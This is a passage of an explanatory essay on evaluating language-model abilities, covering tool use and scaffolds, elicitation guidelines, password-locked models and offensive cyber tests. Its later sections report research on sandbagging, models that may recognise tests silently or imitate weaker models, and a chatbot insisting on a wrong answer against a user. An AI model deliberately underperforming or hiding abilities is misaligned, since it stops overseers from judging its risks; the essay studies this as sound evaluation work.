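A model can know the rule and still fail, because one wrong move makes the whole list wrong. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) objected that the Apple team hadn't compared its results with what a small, constant error rate would produce. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *m* moves with probability *p*ᵐ.

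| Disks | Moves | Perfect list if *p* = 99% | Perfect list if *p* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The real curves are steeper than this. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fits badly, and proposed that small errors in how a model attends to its input build up together until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which the model might go wrong. If the second number is 2, it reduces to

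accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. With *r* = 0.0001, accuracy is nearly 100% for 31 moves, 63% for 100, 14% for 255 and 1% for 1,023. A graph of these numbers looks like a sudden loss of ability, though nothing about the model changes along the way.

They tested the formula on the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks each time, varying how many moves they asked for. They relabeled the disks at random, so that a memorized solution wouldn't work, and gave the models an explicit rule for finding each move. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's test, and the formula fitted the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It also fitted most of their other tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying long numbers. Although a good fit doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right, it shows that a steep drop needn't mean that reasoning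 has broken down at some level of difficulty.

One of Apple's own results also suggests that the missed moves weren't too hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 without an error with ten. Yet the first 1,023 moves of the shortest solution for 12 disks are the same as the solution for ten, because the top ten disks have to go to the third peg first. If the model was following the shortest solution, it failed on moves that it could produce in the smaller puzzle, so the number of moves it had already made doesn't explain the error alone.

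A critic can fairly answer that applying a rule hundreds of times without error is part of reasoning. Most people would make mistakes too, but they might notice an illegal move and go back. The reasoning models had room to check their work and often didn't catch their errors.

### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked the models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of asking them to list the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise rates. Lawsen concluded that Apple's test had failed to "distinguish reasoning from typing".

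Strictly speaking, the models in this test had no tool. They wrote text, as before, but this time the text was a program that a computer could run to produce the 32,767 moves. The test shows that they could state a general method. It is weak evidence that they could work one out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers and the program must appear many times in the models' training data.

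The Apple team makes this point when explaining why it didn't allow tools. It compares the models to a student who complains about having to do calculus by hand when software can give the answer. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. The team also cites the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

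They also ask, less convincingly, how a model that can't reliably carry out steps by itself could be expected to write complex code. But a programmer who would make mistakes in a list of 1,023 moves can write the program in a minute. Khan and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested o4-mini. Without tools, it failed to get five pairs across the river with a boat for three, and sometimes called solvable crossings "logically impossible". With Python, it wrote a program that searched through the possible positions and found a solution.

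The same researchers gave two models Python for a larger crossing, with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Both models started with a faulty plan. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning mode, ran its plan and presented an invalid solution. o4-mini simulated its plan, found that it failed, and switched to one that worked. These are only a few documented conversations, but access to Python can't explain the difference, because both models had it.

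Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, reran Apple's puzzles more systematically. In one condition, a Python interpreter ran the models' code. In another, the models wrote code and then had to work through it themselves. In a third, they could save notes and partial answers and continue in a new reply. With tools, the reasoning models did better than their counterparts without reasoning at every level of difficulty, and they solved river crossings and block puzzles that they had previously failed to solve. There were still some puzzles that neither kind of model solved, so access to an interpreter doesn't guarantee a correct program.

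### A million moves without a tool

A scaffold can make up for slips without running any code that solves the puzzle. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, to move 20 disks. Their software made separate requests for every move. Each request gave the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return only the next move and the resulting position.

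The software collected at least three replies per move and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by three votes. It threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. If a single reply is right with probability *p*, and there is only one likely wrong answer, a lead of *k* votes picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

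With *p* = 99.9% and *k* = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero when each move relies on a single reply. This assumes that errors are independent, which the researchers found to be nearly true. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

The result shows that a small model could apply the rule to almost any position, and its error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew. But the model couldn't have solved the puzzle alone. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the software kept track of the position and corrected the mistakes.

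Apple's results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's title. Reasoning models of 2025 couldn't reliably write out long, exact solutions without tools, even when given the method. That matters to anyone who needs a model to do this, but it is poor evidence that the models couldn't understand the puzzle. None of these experiments shows where accuracy would collapse for the models of late 2026.

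### Analogies in a made-up alphabet

An earlier dispute involved letter-string analogies, in which the solver sees "abcd" change to "abce" and has to change "ijkl" in the same way, to "ijkm". In 2023 the psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 solved such problems, and several other kinds of analogy, about as well as college students or better.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected the models were relying on familiar sequences. In 2024 they gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 similar problems with the alphabet out of order, or with symbols in place of letters, and showed the new alphabet in the prompt. If that alphabet begins h, q, d, w, m, for example, and "hqd" changes to "hqw", then "qdw" should change to "qdm". People did almost as well as before, while the models did much worse. The models could usually name the next letter in the new alphabet when asked, so Lewis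 and Mitchell argued that the models understood the instructions but couldn't apply the analogy flexibly.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems also required counting. To work with an unfamiliar alphabet, a model has to find each letter's position in a list, and language models of the time were bad at that. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it did about as well as people. In their view, counting was an auxiliary factor.

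Their case is stronger than the case for the Hanoi program, because no standard program solves analogies in an alphabet invented for the test. The model had to notice that the last letter moves one place along, since the interpreter couldn't. But people needed no code, and a critic could say that handling an unfamiliar order is what makes analogical reasoning flexible. Writing a program may also do more than help a model count, by leading it to set out the problem step by step. A cleaner test would print each letter's position in the prompt and leave the interpreter off. If the model then succeeded, difficulty with counting would be the likely cause of the earlier failures.

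### How much tools and scaffolds add

In 2024 METR compared the effect of better tools with the effect of further training. Its agents attempted 195 tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering research questions, with up to 500,000 tokens per task. With a simple scaffold, the original GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version succeeded on 30%.

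METR then kept that version and added better prompts, more tools, and a copy of the model trained on human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at every step. The final agent scored 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a tester can lower a score by choosing an elaborate scaffold.

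These numbers are rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4, so better prompting might have narrowed the first gap. It also tried a limited set of techniques and expected others to find larger gains.

A more recent comparison shows a much larger effect. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), which tests models on logic puzzles, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 0.3% of the puzzles when asked directly. On 30 puzzles that it attempted both ways, it solved nine more, a gain of 30 percentage points, when it could work as an agent, checking its progress and correcting its course.

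With extended thinking turned on, the model gained much less from working as an agent. On a set of 84 puzzles, it solved 28.6% when asked directly and 33.3% as an agent. The scaffold and written reasoning seem to help in much the same way, by giving the model a chance to find and fix mistakes. A score without either would have badly underestimated what the model could do. The gain from a scaffold therefore depends on both the task and what the model can already do in a single reply, so METR's 8 points can't serve as a general correction for missing tools.

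### Where the model ends

Everyone in these disputes could agree on the results and still disagree about whether to credit a success to the model alone, to the model with its usual tools, or to the whole product.

The bare model is the trained network that turns tokens into probabilities. Harding and Sharadin count only this network as the model, and treat even the tokenizer and the method of picking tokens as background conditions. On their view, METR's two versions of GPT-4 are different models because training changed the network, so the 25-point gain was a difference between models, while the 8-point gain came from a better setup for one of them.

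Harding and Sharadin also argue that it makes sense to count a feature of the setup as part of the model if testers hold it fixed in every evaluation. If every test of a model included a Python interpreter, for example, we could evaluate the two as one system. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, the interpreter belongs to the setup because Apple forbade tools and others allowed them. For very complex scaffolds, Harding and Sharadin suggest speaking of a new model. Meyerson and colleagues' system, with its million separate decisions and its votes, is a good candidate.

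Under this rule, oddly, if testers all began to provide Python next year, today's network would become part of a "model" that can count long lists, even though nobody had changed the network. Harding and Sharadin accept that the choice is largely a convention, to be judged by how useful it is. The rule is therefore good for keeping comparisons consistent, but we can't use it to decide which comparison we need.

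Treating the interpreter as a background condition doesn't settle whether the success is the model's own either. Some setups supply the answer, like the prompt that gives the sum of two numbers and tells the model to output it. An interpreter that runs the model's own program is different, because it runs the program whether or not it is correct. A tool that came with a ready-made Hanoi solver would be much closer to the prompt that contains the answer.

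### Choosing the line to suit the question

Whether success with a tool shows understanding depends on which part of the task the tool took over. If a test is meant to measure careful step-by-step work, an interpreter does that work for the model, and Apple was right to exclude it. If the test is about grasping the structure of a puzzle, a correct program is better evidence than a long list of moves, provided the model didn't just remember it. A tester could check for this by changing a rule. If disks may move only between neighboring pegs, the usual program makes illegal moves, and ten disks need 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 moves instead of 1,023. That variant is also well known, so it would be better to invent a new one.

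A model can also reason poorly and still get the right answer with a tool. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that access to tools raised models' final scores by up to 19.3 points, but that their reasoning often became shallower, and became less coherent the more they used the tools. Someone studying a model's understanding should therefore read its program and explanation as well as its answer.

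A test for risk should include tools, because an attacker can use any that are available and doesn't care whether the model or a tool produced the result. METR recommends leaving a safety margin for improvements that come after a test, including those by outsiders who steal a model's weights. A tester should try the strongest scaffold that a capable attacker could build, since a failure without tools provides very little evidence about the danger.

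Usefulness depends on the whole product, including the tools and default settings its users get. If an assistant has a code interpreter but miscounts because it didn't use the interpreter, the error is a full failure by this standard, even if the same model would have succeeded when told to write a program. But a company whose staff always work with the interpreter on has little reason to reject a model for miscounting with it off.

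## When repeated failure is evidence that an ability is absent

A model may fail a task despite good prompts, many tries, a large budget and useful tools. That is better evidence of a missing ability than one wrong answer in a chat window. We can estimate how much better with a formula for the odds:

odds of absence after a failure = odds before × *P*(fail if absent) / *P*(fail if present)

Suppose we start with even odds that a model has an ability, and a model without it would fail the test 98% of the time. In a casual test, a model with the ability might fail 70% of the time because of poor wording or bad luck. Failure is then 0.98 / 0.70 = 1.4 times as likely without the ability as with it, so a failure raises the probability that the ability is absent from 50% to about 58%. In a thorough test, a model with the ability might fail only 5% of the time. The ratio is then 19.6, and a failure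 raises the probability of absence from 50% to about 95%.

Testers who want to show that an ability is absent therefore have to make sure that a model with the ability would rarely fail, and they need a way to check this. The conclusion also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test. Someone who was 90% sure that the model had the ability should be only about 69% sure that it doesn't after the model fails the thorough test.

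### Tries that share a flaw

Ten failures in the same setup may be no more evidence that an ability is absent than one failure, because the tries share the setup's faults. Suppose 70% of casual setups have a fault, such as a broken tool, that makes an able model fail every time, and the model always succeeds in the other 30%. An able model will then fail all ten tries 70% of the time, as often as it fails a single try. If ten casual tests were independent, failing all of them would multiply the odds of absence by 1.4 ten times, or by about 29, and the probability of absence would reach 97%.

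In this case, the nine extra failures slightly lower the probability that the ability is absent, from 58% to 54%, because a model without the ability would have had ten chances to pass by luck.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence that an ability is absent if the tester changes the setup between tries, using new wording, different tools and other questions that need the same ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends varied test items for this reason. But varying the questions doesn't help if the model has to use the same broken tool for all of them.

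### METR's guidelines

METR has published guidelines for keeping models from failing tests of abilities they have. METR wrote them in the time of GPT-4, mainly for testing what AI agents can do on their own. Testers who follow them experiment on a development set of tasks and use a separate test set for the final score.

The tester begins with basic elicitation. This means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, if it can't already, and giving it a command line, room to reason in writing and a way to manage long tasks. The tester should use the best-performing version of the model and scaffold available. The main risk at this stage is a weak scaffold, which can make every later failure look like a limit of the model.

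Next, the tester reads the failed runs and sorts the failures by how easy they would be to fix.

| Type of failure | Examples | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds; a bug cuts off the instructions; the model submits unchecked work with plenty of tokens left | Fix the problem and rerun or continue the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, or struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Leave it as a failure, after trying to fix it on the development set |
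| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and leave any failures that remain |

METR treats some kinds of repetition as a sign that a failure is spurious, rather than as evidence of a missing ability. For example, a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are probably has a bad habit that a little training could correct. But METR counts it as a real limit if the model misjudges how many tokens a plan will need, sometimes guessing too high and sometimes too low. A failure is also more likely to be spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could notice and correct it.

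A failure is also spurious if the tester could fix it by always adding the same general facts or advice to the prompt. Failing the car wash question would be spurious if a standing reminder to state the goal fixed such errors in general, but real if only a hint about this errand helped. Li and colleagues found that such general reminders rarely made models more selective across 100 scenarios, so it would be hard to call the failure spurious for the models they tested.

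METR warns that a tester who mistakes a real limit for a spurious failure will overestimate the model, while other mistakes in sorting failures can lead to an underestimate. Some fixable weaknesses also never appear as a distinct failure that a tester could correct. Counting a refused task as a success is especially risky, because the model might have failed it anyway.

The tester works on the development set until they have fixed every known spurious failure and dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They then run the test set and record why each unsuccessful run failed, so that an outside reviewer can check the reasons against the transcripts.

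METR also lists warning signs. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Wildly different scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may also suggest it. If the model does much better on the development set than on the test set, the tester may have fitted the setup too closely to the development tasks. If the total score falls after testers exclude or redo some runs, the testers may be trying to make a dangerous model look safe.

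Finally, the testers add a safety margin for improvements that other people may find later. They declare that the margin is large enough and that they know of no easy way to raise the score a lot. They don't have to show that no such way exists, since another team might try 100 strategies and find one that works. METR suggests checking the declaration by having another team try to beat the score.

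The size of the margin is the weakest part of the procedure, because the 8-point gain that METR measured in 2024 is a poor guide to other models and tasks. METR called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". At that point, METR had not yet used the procedure in a full evaluation or confirmed that the three types of failure differ as it described.

### Official guidance

The AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own elicitation experiments. Before starting, researchers choose a baseline, decide what type of analysis they will do and run a small pilot. They then look for glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They also report methods that didn't work. This saves colleagues from repeating them, and a failure is stronger evidence that an ability is absent when we know what the testers tried.

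In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published advice for outside evaluators. The network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union. Following the institute's protocol, it recommends dividing test questions into three separate sets. A tester with 100 questions might use 3 to explore how the model behaves, 72 to improve the prompt and settings, and 25 for the final score.

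This division keeps testers from choosing a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, which the network calls one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. But it leaves fewer questions for the final test. A model that failed all 25 could still have a success rate of up to about 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in a set usually matters more.

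Testers may also unknowingly get a weaker version of a model, because companies that run the same model may use different settings or compress its weights to save money. Better prompts can't fix this. The network's guidance recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. It also recommends reading the transcripts of failed runs, which may show misread instructions, formatting errors or subtle refusals that an average score would hide.

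The document covers tests that software grades automatically, but not how to interpret the results. It builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for public comments on that draft until March 31, 2026.

### Hiding an ability to test the testers

Even a tester who follows all this advice doesn't know how often a model that has the ability would still fail. Researchers can study this by hiding a known ability in a model and seeing which methods recover it.

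Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Because the password still worked, they knew how well each model could perform. The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

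The most effective method was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a complete program. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and examples from one field sometimes unlocked performance in another field that had a different password.

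The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models became better than Llama 7B but often still did far worse than they could with the password, however many examples they got. So if the examples were poor, failure after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the ability is absent. This is a serious problem when testing for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write good examples of them.

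Without good examples, the researchers could still reward correct answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the model's hidden ability to program and find mistakes in code. It worked less well in mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak one, because the model then rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

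These models may have been easier to unlock than a model with a naturally hidden ability. In a small experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned it later. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that real abilities may be hidden in more complicated ways than behind a single password.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) continued this line of research with two kinds of test model, one with a password and one that had gone through circuit breaking, a type of training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen tasks. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) used these models to compare several methods. The table gives the models' percentage accuracy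 after each method. The "instruct" versions had also learned to follow instructions.

| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the reply for the model | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning with a few added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
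| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

No method was best for every model. On the password-locked models, fine-tuning did much worse than putting five examples in the prompt, but on the circuit-broken base model it did much better. A tester who used only fine-tuning might have concluded that the password-locked instruct model lacked an ability it showed when given five examples.

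These results seem to conflict with those of Greenblatt and colleagues, who found fine-tuning very effective. The number of examples may be one reason. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues used only 4 to 16 in some comparisons. The models and locks were also different.

The last method in the table works on the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between different places in the text. Niyigaba and colleagues compared how the heads worked together when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed, and identified the heads whose connections weakened most. In a separate experiment on four models instructed to underperform, switching those heads off recovered more of the ability than switching off other heads did on average. It lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points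 when the models answered honestly. Outside testers usually can't do this with commercial models because they don't have access to the weights.

Tests with locked models can help estimate the unknown number in the odds formula. Suppose a testing team runs its whole procedure on 20 locked models and recovers the hidden ability in 19. If real models resemble the locked ones, an able model would fail the procedure about 5% of the time. METR suggests a similar check, in which testers run the entire evaluation on a locked model and see whether the lock changes its final score.

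### Did fine-tuning reveal the ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a model that succeeds afterwards may have learned something new. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning one that doesn't effectively supply the ability. To test whether a model can translate French words, for example, a tester may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, the original model lacks any ability that appears only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning was easy.

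In the password experiments, the password showed that the model already had the ability. Ordinary models have no password, so testers need other evidence, such as how many examples the model needed before it improved. A model can't learn to program from one solved problem, so a large improvement after one example probably came mostly from eliciting an ability the model already had. An improvement after 10,000 examples could easily be new learning.

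Testers can also check whether the model improves on subjects that the examples didn't cover, or give the same training to a second model known to lack the ability. If that second model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill.

Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned locked models on poor answers from the weak model that the locked models were already imitating. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The examples were no better than the answers the locked models were already giving, so the extra training probably weakened the lock rather than teaching the models to do better.

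For some risks, it doesn't matter whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it. If someone who steals a model's weights can make the model dangerous by fine-tuning it on a few examples, the developer needs to know that in either case. The distinction matters more for a model that people can use only through a chat app, where they can't fine-tune it.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can train a model to do this, as in the experiments with passwords, or a model may do it because of goals it acquired in training. Niyigaba and colleagues cite research in which models underperformed in controlled settings without being explicitly told to.

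If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, its repeated failures are poor evidence that it lacks an ability, because sandbagging causes all of them. Sandbagging is an unlikely explanation for a wrong answer about a car wash, but testers can't rule it out so easily for dangerous abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report whenever a model writes that it is being tested. It adds that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no such remarks doesn't show that the model was unaware of the test.

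### Can a test set an upper limit?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can show what a model is able to do but can't set an upper limit on its abilities. Nobody has a principled way of telling whether elicitation has been as good as possible. Further training, a new scaffold or a different way of interacting with the model might turn any failure into a success. A model might also pick up a missing skill from information it comes across during a task.

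On CyberSecEval 2, a computer security test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws known as buffer overflows. A new scaffold from the Naptime project raised this to 71% with one try and 100% with several. An upper limit based on the original 5% would have been too low by a factor of 20.

Mahran (2026) states the argument mathematically in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. A model that can tell more things apart than its evaluator does can always answer as if it saw fewer differences, but it has to treat two things alike if it can't tell them apart. Similarly, a person with normal color vision can pretend to be color-blind, but a color-blind person can't see the missing colors by trying harder. Success on a suitable test therefore shows that a model can make a distinction, but to conclude from failure that it can't, we have to assume that it cooperated.

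Mahran also proves that no test of behavior can distinguish a weak model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly, even with better prompts or a better judge. But the proof concerns what is possible in principle, and Mahran notes that it doesn't show whether a particular model could work out how to imitate a weaker one.

The best reply is to defend a more limited claim than that the model can never do the task. Testers can say that people with certain skills, tools and budgets are unlikely to get the model to do it within, say, the next six months. To support this, the testers need to be better at elicitation than those people, but they don't need to try every possible setup.

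Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of people misusing a model if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, for example because they could fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. But they thought that the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of this, and that evaluators might never match a well-funded state. If attackers steal the weights, they can fine-tune the model too, and evaluators lose much of their advantage.

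According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to match their elicitation to the abilities of people likely to misuse a model and to the model's expected use. The AI Security Institute considers how well different malicious actors could write prompts, judge the results and pay for computing power.

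AISI's time horizons are a good example of how to report such results. AISI states the success rate, token limit and type of task for each horizon, so it is clear that the estimate doesn't cover an attacker with a much larger budget.

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is more convincing when the model falls far short of that ability. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A better scaffold would improve GPT-2, but its abilities are so far below any dangerous level that the improvement would hardly matter. The paper predicts that this argument will become less useful as models improve, because systems that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities.

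*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues, in reply to Barnett and Thiergart, that policymakers can treat test results as lower bounds and leave conservative margins above them. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers express these margins in months or in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The margins also have to cover the time until the next round of tests.

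A failed evaluation can be strong evidence by itself that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart go too far in denying this, though they are right that no test can rule out the model succeeding under some other setup. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, one failure should considerably lower our estimate of the chance that the model has it. But a 95% probability that an ability is absent may not be high enough when the ability is dangerous. A company that tested for 20 dangerous abilities and found each one absent with 95% probability should expect to be wrong about one of them.

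The reply is also weaker for AI systems that act on their own, because what certain people can get a model to do doesn't limit what it could do without them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system with harmful goals might use abilities that no tester had managed to bring out.

### The Cooling Tower exercise

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model didn't complete Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment.

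Mythos Preview failed the exercise on attacking industrial systems, but the institute noted that it had become stuck in the parts involving ordinary IT systems, so the result didn't necessarily show a weakness in operational technology. A model that gets stuck before the industrial part fails the exercise whether or not it could have handled that part. The ratio in the odds formula is therefore close to 1, and the failure is almost no evidence about the ability the exercise was meant to test. A tester could measure that ability more directly by starting the model after the IT sections.

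The failure was evidence that this version of Mythos Preview couldn't reliably complete the whole attack with the setup and budget AISI used. But AISI expected it to do better with more than the 100 million tokens allowed, because it was still improving at that limit.

In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI noted that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimates, even without a new release. The newer version's success doesn't prove that the April version could have completed Cooling Tower, because the model had changed. But anyone who had concluded from the April result that "Mythos Preview" couldn't complete it, without specifying the version, would have been wrong within weeks.

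## How to read an informal public test

The car wash question began as a post on the social network Mastodon. A user called Kevin had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. Jo reports that the post drew 1,499 points and 943 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Many comments were about whether language models can infer the unstated facts that people take for granted.

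According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, most people on social media reacted in one of two ways. Skeptics saw confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent ("Forget the Turing test if an LLM can't pass the car wash test"), while defenders blamed the question ("Stupid and unclear example"). Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said instead that the models that failed were mostly small ones or had their thinking switched off.

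The defenders have a point because, as a commenter on Hacker News (2026) noted, the question leaves out the car's location, so the car could already be at the car wash. But the models that answered "walk" usually gave the short distance as their reason, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed 14 times out of 20 when Jo's system prompt placed the car in the user's driveway. To check Hay's explanation, we would need results from many models under known settings, but Kevin had only four replies from four apps.

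### Opper's test of 53 models

Opper, whose software connects developers to many companies' models, ran a much larger test, in which Wunderlich asked each of 53 models the question once, then ten more times. Every model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. The test used no system prompt and left all other settings at the providers' defaults.

In the first round, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. The table shows the second round.

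| Correct replies out of 10 | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, all Llama models |

The share of correct replies hardly changed between the first round (11 out of 53, or 21%) and the second (106 out of 530, or 20%). Wunderlich writes that the results got worse in the second round, but the standard had become stricter, because a model now had to be right ten times in a row to count as reliable. If we instead count every model that was right at least once in ten tries, 20 models pass.

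Several models' results changed between the rounds. GLM-4.7 was wrong in the first round and then right in 6 tries out of 10. Perplexity's Sonar was right in the first round and then wrong in all ten tries, so the article's list of 33 models that "never" got it right wrongly includes Sonar. Still, Sonar's right answer hardly counts as a success, because its stated reason was that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them causes pollution, and that driving 50 meters is therefore cleaner.

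The default settings may have lowered some models' scores. GPT-5.2 failed all ten tries in Opper's test. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks asked it a similar question in the ChatGPT app with thinking switched on, and it passed. That was a single try with different wording, so it doesn't prove that the default setting caused the ten failures, but it is a reason not to conclude from them that GPT-5.2 can't answer the question.

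Opper also has a commercial interest in how people explain the failures. It sells tools that supply models with examples and background information, and the article recommends this kind of "context engineering" as a remedy. Wunderlich didn't test whether Opper's tools fix the car wash question. The counts don't depend on his explanation, and Opper has published the data behind them.

To find out whether people would do better, Opper had the survey platform Rapidata give 10,000 people the same two options. Only 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich concludes that GPT-5, which answered correctly 7 times out of 10, was about as reliable as the average person.

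The comparison is rough. Ten replies are too few to estimate GPT-5's success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. The models also had to give reasons, whereas the people had, in Wunderlich's words, "two buttons and no time to think". Each person answered only once, so the 71.5% may mean that about seven people in ten would be right every time, which is different from one model being right on some tries and wrong on others. The survey is still useful evidence against the claim that anyone who fails this question must lack everyday reasoning, since nearly 3,000 people failed it.

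### How newer models answer

Opper later built a site where visitors can ask several models the same question at once. In one poll on the car wash question, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all recommended driving. In another, *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 again recommended driving, but Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 recommended walking. In a third, GPT-5.5 recommended walking because it is good for your health.

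Newer models did better in polls. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 both chose to drive in one Opper poll. In another, five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, answered correctly right away, and Sonar Pro switched from walking to driving after a round of debate. So the leading models of mid-2026 seem to pass more often than those of February. But these are single replies, and companies have since replaced several of the models, so the polls give only a rough idea of how the models of late 2026 would answer.

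Professional reporters can also get opposite results. On April 28, 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry" and could also handle the car wash question. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported that both questions now worked in ChatGPT. The same day, a reporter for TechRadar (2026) tried the car wash question on GPT-5.5 and was told to walk.

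### Counting letters and comparing decimals

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" spread in the summer of 2024. ChatGPT and many other chatbots answered two, but there are three. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces a conversation in which a user spelled the word out and counted all three. ChatGPT replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" and repeated that there were two.

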